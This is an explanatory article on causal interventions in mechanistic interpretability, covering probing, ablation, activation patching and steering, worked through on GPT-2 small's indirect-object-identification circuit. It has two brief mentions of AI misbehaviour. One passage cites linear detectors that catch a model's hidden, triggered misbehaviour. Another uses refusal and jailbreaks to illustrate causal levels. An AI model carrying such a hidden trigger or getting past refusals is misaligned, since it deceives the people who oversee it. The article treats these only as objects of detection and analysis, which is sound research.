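# Which interventions support which causal claims in mechanistic interpretability

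## How researchers intervene on a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using constants called weights that it learns from data. Researchers with access to the weights can record every intermediate number, or activation, that a run produces. In an intervention, they overwrite one or more activations in the middle of a run, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. The target, called a component, may be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron or a direction in activation space.

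The logic of these interventions comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date its wider popularity in interpretability to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to score the neurons and attention heads of language models. Much of the work just before that had only read activations, often without testing its claims causally.

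### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of these reads the current vectors, computes an update for each one, and adds it to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream, which does no computation of its own.

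In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Substituting each layer into the next shows that the final stream is a plain sum of the token embeddings $h_0$ and everything the blocks have added along the way. A last matrix converts the final vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

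An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token position to another. At position $i$, a head adds to the stream

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how well a "query" vector computed at position $i$ matches a "key" vector computed at position $j$. When the weight is high, researchers say that the head attends from $i$ to $j$. Where a head attends is a separate matter from what it copies, which depends on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. The MLP, by contrast, transforms the vector at each position without any view of the others.

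Because a head's output is one term in a sum, a researcher can easily replace it and leave the other terms alone. The result is hard to interpret because every later component takes the altered sum as its input. The change in the final output therefore combines the head's own contribution with any changes in what the later components do.

### A task with a known circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, gets this right almost every time. Mary is the indirect object of the last clause and John is its subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects to look for the parts of GPT-2 small that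 perform the task.

Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Raising $e$ to the logit difference gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. Raising both names' logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so a component that only makes the next word more likely to be a name would have no effect on it, even if the model relies on that component to complete the sentence.

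Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is responsible for a behaviour. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
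|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | Writes there that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attends to "went", using what the previous token heads wrote, and gives the same signal by another route |
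| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | Attends to a name and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final "to" | Takes over name moving when the name movers are disabled |

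At the final "to", the name movers place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and they copy almost any name they attend to. The output of the S-inhibition heads keeps them from attending to "John". This output carries two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where that name first occurred. The position signal has the larger effect.

The negative name movers push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this may limit the model's loss when it is wrong. They noticed the backup name movers only after disabling the name movers, and these backups complicate any attempt to measure a component's importance by removing it. Heads within the same group also differ. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the others in their groups.

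Wang and colleagues also limited the circuit to attention heads and left the MLPs running normally. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so GPT-2 small assigned the wrong name a higher probability. The 26-head circuit therefore describes how information moves between words, assuming the MLPs work normally.

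GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, but its indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is still the usual test case for methods meant to find important components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats the circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, largely because researchers worked it out by hand and tested groups of attention heads as well as single ones.

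### Reading, removing, swapping and pushing

Most experiments on the circuit start from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt lacks whatever produces it. One such pair is

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The corrupted sentence differs from the original by only one token. It is also an ordinary IOI sentence, but its correct answer is "John", so the logit difference, still calculated as Mary minus John, becomes negative.

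**Probing** reads an activation without changing it. A researcher runs GPT-2 small on many sentences of both kinds and records the residual stream $h$ at the final "to". The researcher then trains a small classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, to predict from $h$ alone which of the two people is giving. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activation contains that information in a form a simple function can extract.

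**Ablation** removes a component's information by overwriting its activation during the clean run. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from some other input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This average keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, but erases which name it is and whether any name occurs twice.

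**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another. In noising, the researcher puts head 9.9's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and checks whether the preference for "Mary" weakens. In denoising, the researcher puts the clean output into the corrupted run and checks whether the preference for "Mary" returns. The same method works for facts. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it to non-experts with an example in which an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces its counterpart in a run on "The Colosseum is in". The patch succeeds if the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris".

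Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as names for activation patching. Some authors use one of these names only for a narrower procedure.

**Steering** adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

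A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on prompts with the wanted behaviour minus the average on prompts without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a single prompt pair, $v$ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one. Adding $v$ to the corrupted activation with $\alpha = 1$ gives the clean activation, so steering and denoising are the same. They differ when $v$ is averaged over many prompts or $\alpha$ is large, because the activation may then take a value that no sentence would produce.

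### Why a successful probe does not show use

Suppose a researcher uses a probe on the residual stream at the second "John", after the last layer, to detect whether the name has occurred before. The probe may well succeed, because the duplicate token heads wrote that information at that position and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the residual stream persists unless some component deletes it. But no attention block remains to carry anything from that position to the final "to", so overwriting the activation with random numbers would not change the prediction after "to".

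That case is extreme, but at any layer a probe may extract a property that later components never read. The probe may also have picked up a correlate of the property or, if it is a flexible classifier, computed the answer itself from scattered hints. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard against an overpowered probe, which is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. This comparison does not show that the network uses what the probe found.

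A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can work even if nobody knows whether the network uses the signal it detects. The same survey describes a 2024 experiment in which simple linear detectors identified a model's hidden, triggered misbehaviour with a score above 99% on a standard measure of classification, where 50% is chance. Explaining the misbehaviour requires knowing whether the network uses the signal, and to find out, researchers have to change something in the network.

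### An effect relative to what?

Mueller and colleagues write the effect of an intervention as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ the component, $z_1$ the value it takes naturally, $z_2$ the value the researcher forces on it, and $m$ the metric. The claim "this head matters" specifies only $z$. In the IOI circuit, different choices for the rest give different answers about whether a head matters.

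The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with values from sentences in which the repeated name stood in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they patched the same heads with values from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, the reduction was under 8% of that size. These heads pass on the position of the repeated name, which the second set of sentences did not change.

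Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the giver, as in the pair above, changes both the indirect object and its position. Using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the second prompt instead changes the indirect object but keeps its position fixed. Replacing the second "John" with a third name removes the repetition.

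The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which heads a search finds. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked induction head 5.5 second of all 144 heads by the effect of noising when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. None of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two original names instead.

A third way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embedding of the second "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the name and counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by logit difference, they detected one of the two main duplicate token heads with noise and neither with swapping. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, though other evidence indicates that this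 head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping.

They compared metrics using the same swap. Only one of the two negative name movers stood out when they measured the probability of the right name, but both stood out when they measured the logit difference. They were denoising, and the probability of "Mary" is already low in a corrupted run, so a harmful head has little room to lower it further.

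The effect of an intervention can also depend on the inputs, so an effect measured on one set of prompt templates is evidence only about those templates. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object ("Mary had a good day."), the mean logit difference dropped to 1.23 and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too, a pattern that did not occur with the original templates.

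After choosing the inputs, the replacement values and the metric, a researcher must still choose the direction of the patch. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested head 9.9, a name mover, on 1,000 prompt pairs. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest such effect of any head. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Researchers could therefore argue that 9.9 is the most important head in the network or that the network barely needs it, depending on which result they cite.

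Both numbers are sound, but they measure different things. One claim is that GPT-2 small needs head 9.9, and another is that the head's output is enough to bring "Mary" back. A further claim is that this output would have the same effect in an unrelated sentence. A much larger one is that the 26 heads together carry out the procedure of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. Which change to the network would support each of these claims?

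## Stating the claim before choosing the intervention

No single experiment could confirm the claim that "head 9.9 moves the indirect object's name to the end of the sentence", because it doesn't specify what to change in the network, which sentences to use, or what to measure. A researcher has to settle those points first and turn the claim into a quantity that an experiment can estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly.

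For experiments on networks, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the estimand as an average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of inputs, $\Pi$ is the population of interventions, and $Y$ is the score of a single run. Changing either population changes the claim. Asiaee gives the example of a test that swaps each of several internal variables with probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$ the average score describes the network under mild disturbance, and with $p = 0.5$ under severe disturbance. Both tests use the same network, inputs and score, but a high average in one does not imply a high average in the other.

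One estimand for head 9.9 is the average drop in logit difference, over sentences from the 15 IOI templates, when we replace the head's output at the final "to" with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. A claim about this drop is much narrower than the original sentence, which also suggests that the head's output is enough to produce the name and that it would work in other sentences. Each of those suggestions needs its own estimand.

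### Four causal claims and one that is not causal

Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $x'$ its corrupted partner, and $C(x)$ the activation of component $C$ on $x$. Let $m(x)$ be the metric on a run without intervention, and $m(x \mid do(C=c))$ the metric when the researcher overwrites $C$'s activation with $c$.

A **necessity claim** is that the behaviour fails or weakens when the network loses the component's contribution. With $\bar c$ as the replacement value, the share of the behaviour lost is

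$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(x)] - \mathbb{E}[m(x \mid do(C=\bar c))]}{\mathbb{E}[m(x)]}.$$

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* to study how language models learn to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A score of 1 means the model no longer prefers the correct verb. If the claim is true, head 9.9 should score above zero, and the size of the score matters as much as its sign.

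A **sufficiency claim** is that supplying the component's contribution produces the behaviour in a stated setting. If the setting is a corrupted run, the share of the behaviour recovered is

$$\mathrm{Suf}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(x' \mid do(C=C(x)))] - \mathbb{E}[m(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[m(x)] - \mathbb{E}[m(x')]}.$$

For head 9.9, the sufficiency claim predicts that patching its clean output into a run on the sentence where Mary is the giver will restore the preference for "Mary". Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, as the behaviour occurring when only the component is active, but the test they give is denoising, which leaves the other components active. Those components process the corrupted prompt, and the later ones also respond to the patched activation, so a good score shows that the component is enough with the help of the rest of the network.

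The recovery formula can also give a positive score to a patch that only damages the model. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, leaving the two names equally likely, brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit or log probability separately for this reason. Asiaee calculates recovery for each prompt pair and sets negative values to zero, which would give a harmful head, such as a negative name mover, the same score as a head that does nothing.

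A **transfer claim** is that the state a component carries has the same effect in a different context. Let $t$ be a prompt from the new context, $s$ the prompt that supplies the state, and $r$ a control prompt that matches $s$ except in the content under study. The claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,m_s(t \mid do(C=C(s))) - m_s(t \mid do(C=C(r)))\,] > 0,$$

where $m_s$ measures the output that the state from $s$ should produce. To test head 9.9, $t$ could be "After the concert, the singer waved to". The prompt $s$ would be the IOI sentence in which John gives the drink, and $r$ the version in which Mary gives it. The metric is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Both source sentences contain both names, so the mere mention of Mary cannot explain a positive difference.

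Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why transfer needs its own test. In three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke found attention heads that the models needed for tasks such as arithmetic and whose activations contained readable task information. But none of the heads tested for transfer carried the computation cleanly into another prompt.

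A **structural claim** is that the network's internal variables relate to one another as a proposed algorithm says. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents such an algorithm as a graph of input, inner and output nodes. Anyone can force an inner node to a chosen value and work out what the algorithm would then output. An alignment map assigns part of the network's activations, $C_Z$, to each inner variable $Z$. The claim is that, for a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$,

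$$\mathcal{N}(b \mid do(C_Z = C_Z(s))) = \mathcal{A}(b \mid do(Z = Z(s))),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the network's output and $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm's. Making the same swap in both is an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

A simple algorithm for IOI has one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and outputs the name in the other position. The base is the usual sentence about Mary and John, where the repeated name came second. The source is "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ring to", where it came first. If the variable is set to its source value while the algorithm runs on the base sentence, the algorithm outputs "John". If the S-inhibition heads hold this variable, copying their outputs from the source run into the base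 run should make GPT-2 small prefer "John" too, although the correct completions of the original sentences are "Mary" and "Bob".

Probing tests the claim of **decodability**, which requires only that $P(g(h)=c)$ is well above chance on new prompts, where $g$ is the probe, $h$ is the activation and $c$ is the property. A probe that predicts the repeated name from the S-inhibition heads' output supports none of the four causal claims.

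| Claim | Matching experiment | Control it needs | What a positive result supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Probing, with no intervention | A probe trained on random labels | A simple function can extract the property | The network uses the property |
| Necessity | Ablation or noising | The same ablation on random components and on unrelated tasks | Removing the contribution weakens the behaviour on these prompts | No other component could do the job |
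| Sufficiency | Denoising or steering | A source without the relevant content, or a random vector of equal length | Supplying the contribution produces some or all of the behaviour in this setting | The network needs the component, or normally uses this route |
| Transfer | Patching into a prompt from another context | Sources with the same computation or the same answer, and random ones | The state keeps its effect in the contexts tested | The effect holds in every context |
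| Structural | Interchange interventions with a fixed alignment map | A rival algorithm that predicts different outputs for some swaps | The network matches the algorithm on the swaps tested | No other algorithm or map would match as well |

A negative result does not rule out that a network uses a feature, because another pathway may do the same work when the feature is removed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of a method for breaking activations down into features. They also note that a positive result can mislead, because a patch may change the answer through a pathway that the network did not use before the intervention.

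### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns whether A and B occur together. The next, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The highest, counterfactual, concerns whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one level generally does not settle a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

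To test for association, the researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused ($y=1$) or complied ($y=0$) and records a representation $h$ at some layer. If $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, then $h$ helps predict refusal, which supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might, for example, detect violent wording and affect both $h$ and the decision to refuse.

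To intervene, the researcher replaces $h$ with a fixed value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h=\tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

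For a counterfactual, the researcher starts with one successful jailbreak $x_0$ and the representation $h_0$ and harmful answer $y_0$ from that run. The researcher then looks for a value $\tilde h$ for which the output $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)$ would have been a refusal. Finding one supports a claim about that run only, and a different jailbreak may need a different change.

A claim at a higher level can therefore be narrower. In this example, the counterfactual result covers a single prompt, while the interventional result covers a population of prompts. Someone who wants to know how a defence will perform next month may learn more from the interventional result, if the tested prompts resemble next month's.

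### When the evidence fits more than one explanation

Even an experiment at the right level may be consistent with several explanations. Suppose one researcher thinks the output of the S-inhibition heads holds the repeated name itself, and another thinks it holds the place where that name first occurred. They run GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and patch in the heads' outputs from the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". This changes both the repeated name and the place where it first occurred, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

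If the output holds a name, the network should now avoid "Mary" and answer "John". If the output holds a position, the network should avoid the name that appears first, which is also "Mary", and again answer "John". Testing ten thousand pairs of this kind would measure the effect of the patch precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the output holds a name or a position, because both predict the same answer.

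Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with the available experiments. A quantity is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. Here the average effect of the patch is identifiable, but the content of the heads' output is not.

A different source sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", can distinguish the two hypotheses because the repeated name is still John but now comes first. If the researchers patch from this sentence into the original one, the name hypothesis predicts "Mary" and the place hypothesis predicts "John". The heads carry both signals, so each hypothesis is only partly right.

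The same problem affects directions in activation space. Suppose a two-dimensional subspace predicts some behaviour. Any rotated pair of axes describes the same subspace equally well, so the evidence gives no reason to call one axis "honesty" and the other "politeness". Joshi and colleagues say that naming the axes requires a further constraint, such as statistical independence.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind claims based on activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant parallel pathways, and the metric must reflect the property of interest. These assumptions matter when a researcher uses a patch's effect to identify the mechanism, but they aren't needed to measure that effect on chosen prompts.

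### What "necessary" means

Researchers disagree about what an experiment must show before they call a component necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, that denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, and that neither result implies the other. Noising head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 0.29, so on their reading the head is necessary to a small degree.

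Joshi and colleagues argue that patching shows only that an intervention is sufficient to shift the output on average. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, $y_{h_S\leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$, where $S$ is the set of components in question. They say a researcher needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed to support such a claim. They nevertheless describe using both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap.

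Part of this dispute is about the word "sufficient". Joshi and colleagues call an intervention sufficient if it is enough to change the output, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda call an activation sufficient if it is enough to restore a behaviour. A noising patch that ruins the answer therefore counts as evidence of sufficiency in Joshi and colleagues' sense, but of necessity in Heimersheim and Nanda's.

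Other researchers call the damage from ablation "necessity". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models process whether a noun refers to a living thing, reports ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections between components in four models. Less than a tenth of the behaviour remained by the study's measure, and the paper infers a "compact necessary core". This result is good evidence that the behaviour depends on something in the group, but it does not show that the behaviour depends on each of the 20 connections, or that removing a different group would do less damage.

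Whether an experiment counts as noising or denoising also depends on which behaviour the researcher is studying. Yao and colleagues copy a component's activation from a run on "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet". They call the component sufficient if the model's prediction changes from "is" to "are". This experiment is denoising if the behaviour is predicting "are", and noising if the behaviour is predicting "is". The IOI pair with the giver swapped can also be labelled either way, because each sentence has its own right answer. A sentence with three unrelated names has no right answer, so only one label fits an experiment that uses it.

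#### Can a rerun answer a counterfactual question?

Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. Abduction means inferring the background conditions of the observed case, action means changing the chosen variable, and prediction means working out the result under the same conditions. In medicine, abduction involves guesswork because nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching carries out only the action step.

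For a neural network, however, the other two steps are easy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph, in which the input determines every internal value. Asiaee likewise notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention leave no randomness inside the network. The background conditions are therefore the input, which the researcher already has, and the network itself serves as the structural model. Rerunning it on the same prompt with one activation changed shows exactly what the output would have been. (If the model chooses its words by random sampling, the researcher must also fix the random draws or compare logits.)

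Joshi and colleagues allow for this in their guide for classifying methods, where they count patching as counterfactual evidence when the question is about a single prompt. They also list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Their objection is stronger for concepts than for components. To find out what a model would have done had it not considered a request dangerous, a researcher first needs a map from activations to the concept of danger, which does not come with the network.

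Ablation and noising can show that a component was necessary for a particular output, given a particular replacement value, but they leave several things unknown.

The claim should specify what the experiment holds fixed. When head 9.9 loses its normal output, backup heads may compensate. Letting them respond gives the total effect of the removal, while freezing them at their clean values excludes their compensation. Both are valid counterfactuals. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that a component's patching effect can include an interaction with the rest of the network. This interaction disappears if, for example, the component and the rest of the network contribute to the output separately and additively.

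Bleher (2026) also points out, in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, that setting a neuron to zero can put a network into a state that no input would produce. In small networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane, Bleher instead changes the input until the chosen neurons are inactive, then observes which other neurons change. This keeps the network in states it can reach, but it changes the original input, which Pearl's method would hold fixed. The question "What if this neuron had been inactive?" can therefore have a different answer under each method.

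A large drop after an ablation also does not rule out that another component could have produced the behaviour, for example after further training. If either of two components is enough, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, so a small drop does not show that the removed component was idle. Joshi and colleagues' guide includes "No alternative achieves same behaviour" as an example of evidence for necessity, but that is a much stronger claim than the counterfactual in their formula, and "irreplaceable" would be a clearer word for it than "necessary".

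A rerun gives the answer for only one input, so a claim about other sentences needs further tests or an argument that the network will process them the same way.

### Choosing the verb

Many overstatements come from a single verb. Joshi and colleagues used the same guide in a pilot study of 186 published claims and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

"Encodes" is especially ambiguous. The guide places it at the counterfactual level, alongside "represents" and "computes", but the same paper's closing checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A reader who sees the word elsewhere is unlikely to know which meaning the writer intended. "A linear probe recovers the repeated name from these heads" and "later heads use the repeated name from these heads" are both clearer, and only the second needs an intervention.

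Saying that a component "mediates" an effect implies that changing the input alters the component's activation, and that this alteration changes the output. Suppose that ablating a head damages the answer, but the head's activation is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. The network may need the head, perhaps as a constant, but the head does not mediate the difference between those prompts. Noising tests both parts of the claim together, because it inserts the activation that the changed input produces.

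A steering result supports the claim that a vector "controls" an output if the output changes reliably with the strength $\alpha$ of the added vector. But the model may never use that vector on ordinary inputs. Joshi and colleagues point out that the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. They recommend testing whether it works on other kinds of prompts and whether its effects are specific before describing it as a variable in the model's own computation.

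Saying that a set of components "is the circuit for" a task suggests that the components are together sufficient for it, that each one contributes, and that no other set would do. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "the circuit" may be just a convenient name for what the researchers found, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest possible set. Describing the IOI result as "a circuit of 26 heads that performs the task on these templates, with the MLPs running normally" avoids the claim of uniqueness and states the conditions.

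The phrase "moves the name", used for head 9.9 at the start, can be replaced with the head's two patching results. Denoising the head raises the logit difference by a large amount, and noising it lowers the logit difference by a small amount. Neither result shows what the head's output would do in a sentence about a concert.

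## Testing whether a component is necessary

To test whether GPT-2 small needs head 9.9 for indirect object identification, a researcher ablates the head and measures the drop in performance, in six steps:

1. Choose the component and the token positions, and check that the code changes that component alone.
2. Choose the replacement value, which determines what information the network loses.
3. Choose the inputs. If the component came out of a search, measure its effect on prompts that the search did not use.
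4. Choose a metric with room to fall.
5. Run the network with and without the ablation, and average the difference over the inputs.
6. Ablate random components of the same number and type for comparison, and repeat the original ablation on unrelated tasks.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims*, Huang (2026) tested whether individual attention heads in GPT-2 small were necessary for completing a repeated list of four random words, as in "apple river stone cloud. apple river stone", where the next word is "cloud". Existing code that Huang audited failed to isolate single heads. It set a head-sized slice of the attention block's output to zero, but by that point the matrix $W_O$ has already mixed the twelve heads together, so the slice contains something from all of them. The intervention should come just before $W_O$, where each head still has its own slice. Across all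 144 heads, the effects measured in the two places had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

Huang measured the log probability of the correct answer because accuracy could miss an ablation's effect on either task. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so an ablation could greatly lower the probability of the correct answer without changing the model's top prediction. On the second task, adding two numbers, the model got nothing right, so its accuracy could not fall.

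Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them again on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind reached 0.412.

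A drop in accuracy after ablation is hard to interpret without comparing it to the drop from ablating random units. For each of many grammatical phenomena, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units that a search had linked to it, and accuracy fell by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units lowered accuracy by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with which units the search chose.

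Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, build the comparison into their necessity score:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(S)$ is the accuracy after ablating the set $S$, $\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the intact network, and $R$ is a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs as $S$. A score of zero means that ablating $S$ lowered accuracy no more than ablating $R$ did.

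### What the replacement removes

The four common replacement values remove different things.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the network loses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every input | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average over a reference set | Whatever varies across the reference set | How much does the network depend on that variation? |
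| Resample | The component's value on another, randomly drawn input | The match between the output and the current input | What happens if the component's output belongs to a different input? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Everything specific to the current input | How well can the rest of the network do without that information? |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last of these and explained why the others tend to give larger effects. Replacing an activation deletes information about the current input, but it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a researcher replaces head 9.9's output with its value from a sentence about Alice. GPT-2 small then loses a signal for "Mary" and gains one for "Alice", and either change may affect its predictions.

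The optimal constant for a component $C$ is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{N}(X \mid do(C=a)),\, \mathcal{N}(X)\big)\big],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated network's predictions are from the intact network's. No replacement that is independent of the current input can do less damage on average. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and each of those constants does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Since $a^*$ also contains no information about the current input, any damage beyond the optimal figure must come from spoofing.

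Li and Janson found that, for the median head or MLP on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect.

In optimal ablation, the researcher fits the constant to prompts from the task, so the constant can supply anything those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. A component that contributes only this shared information would appear unimportant. The method also requires a separate optimisation run for each component.

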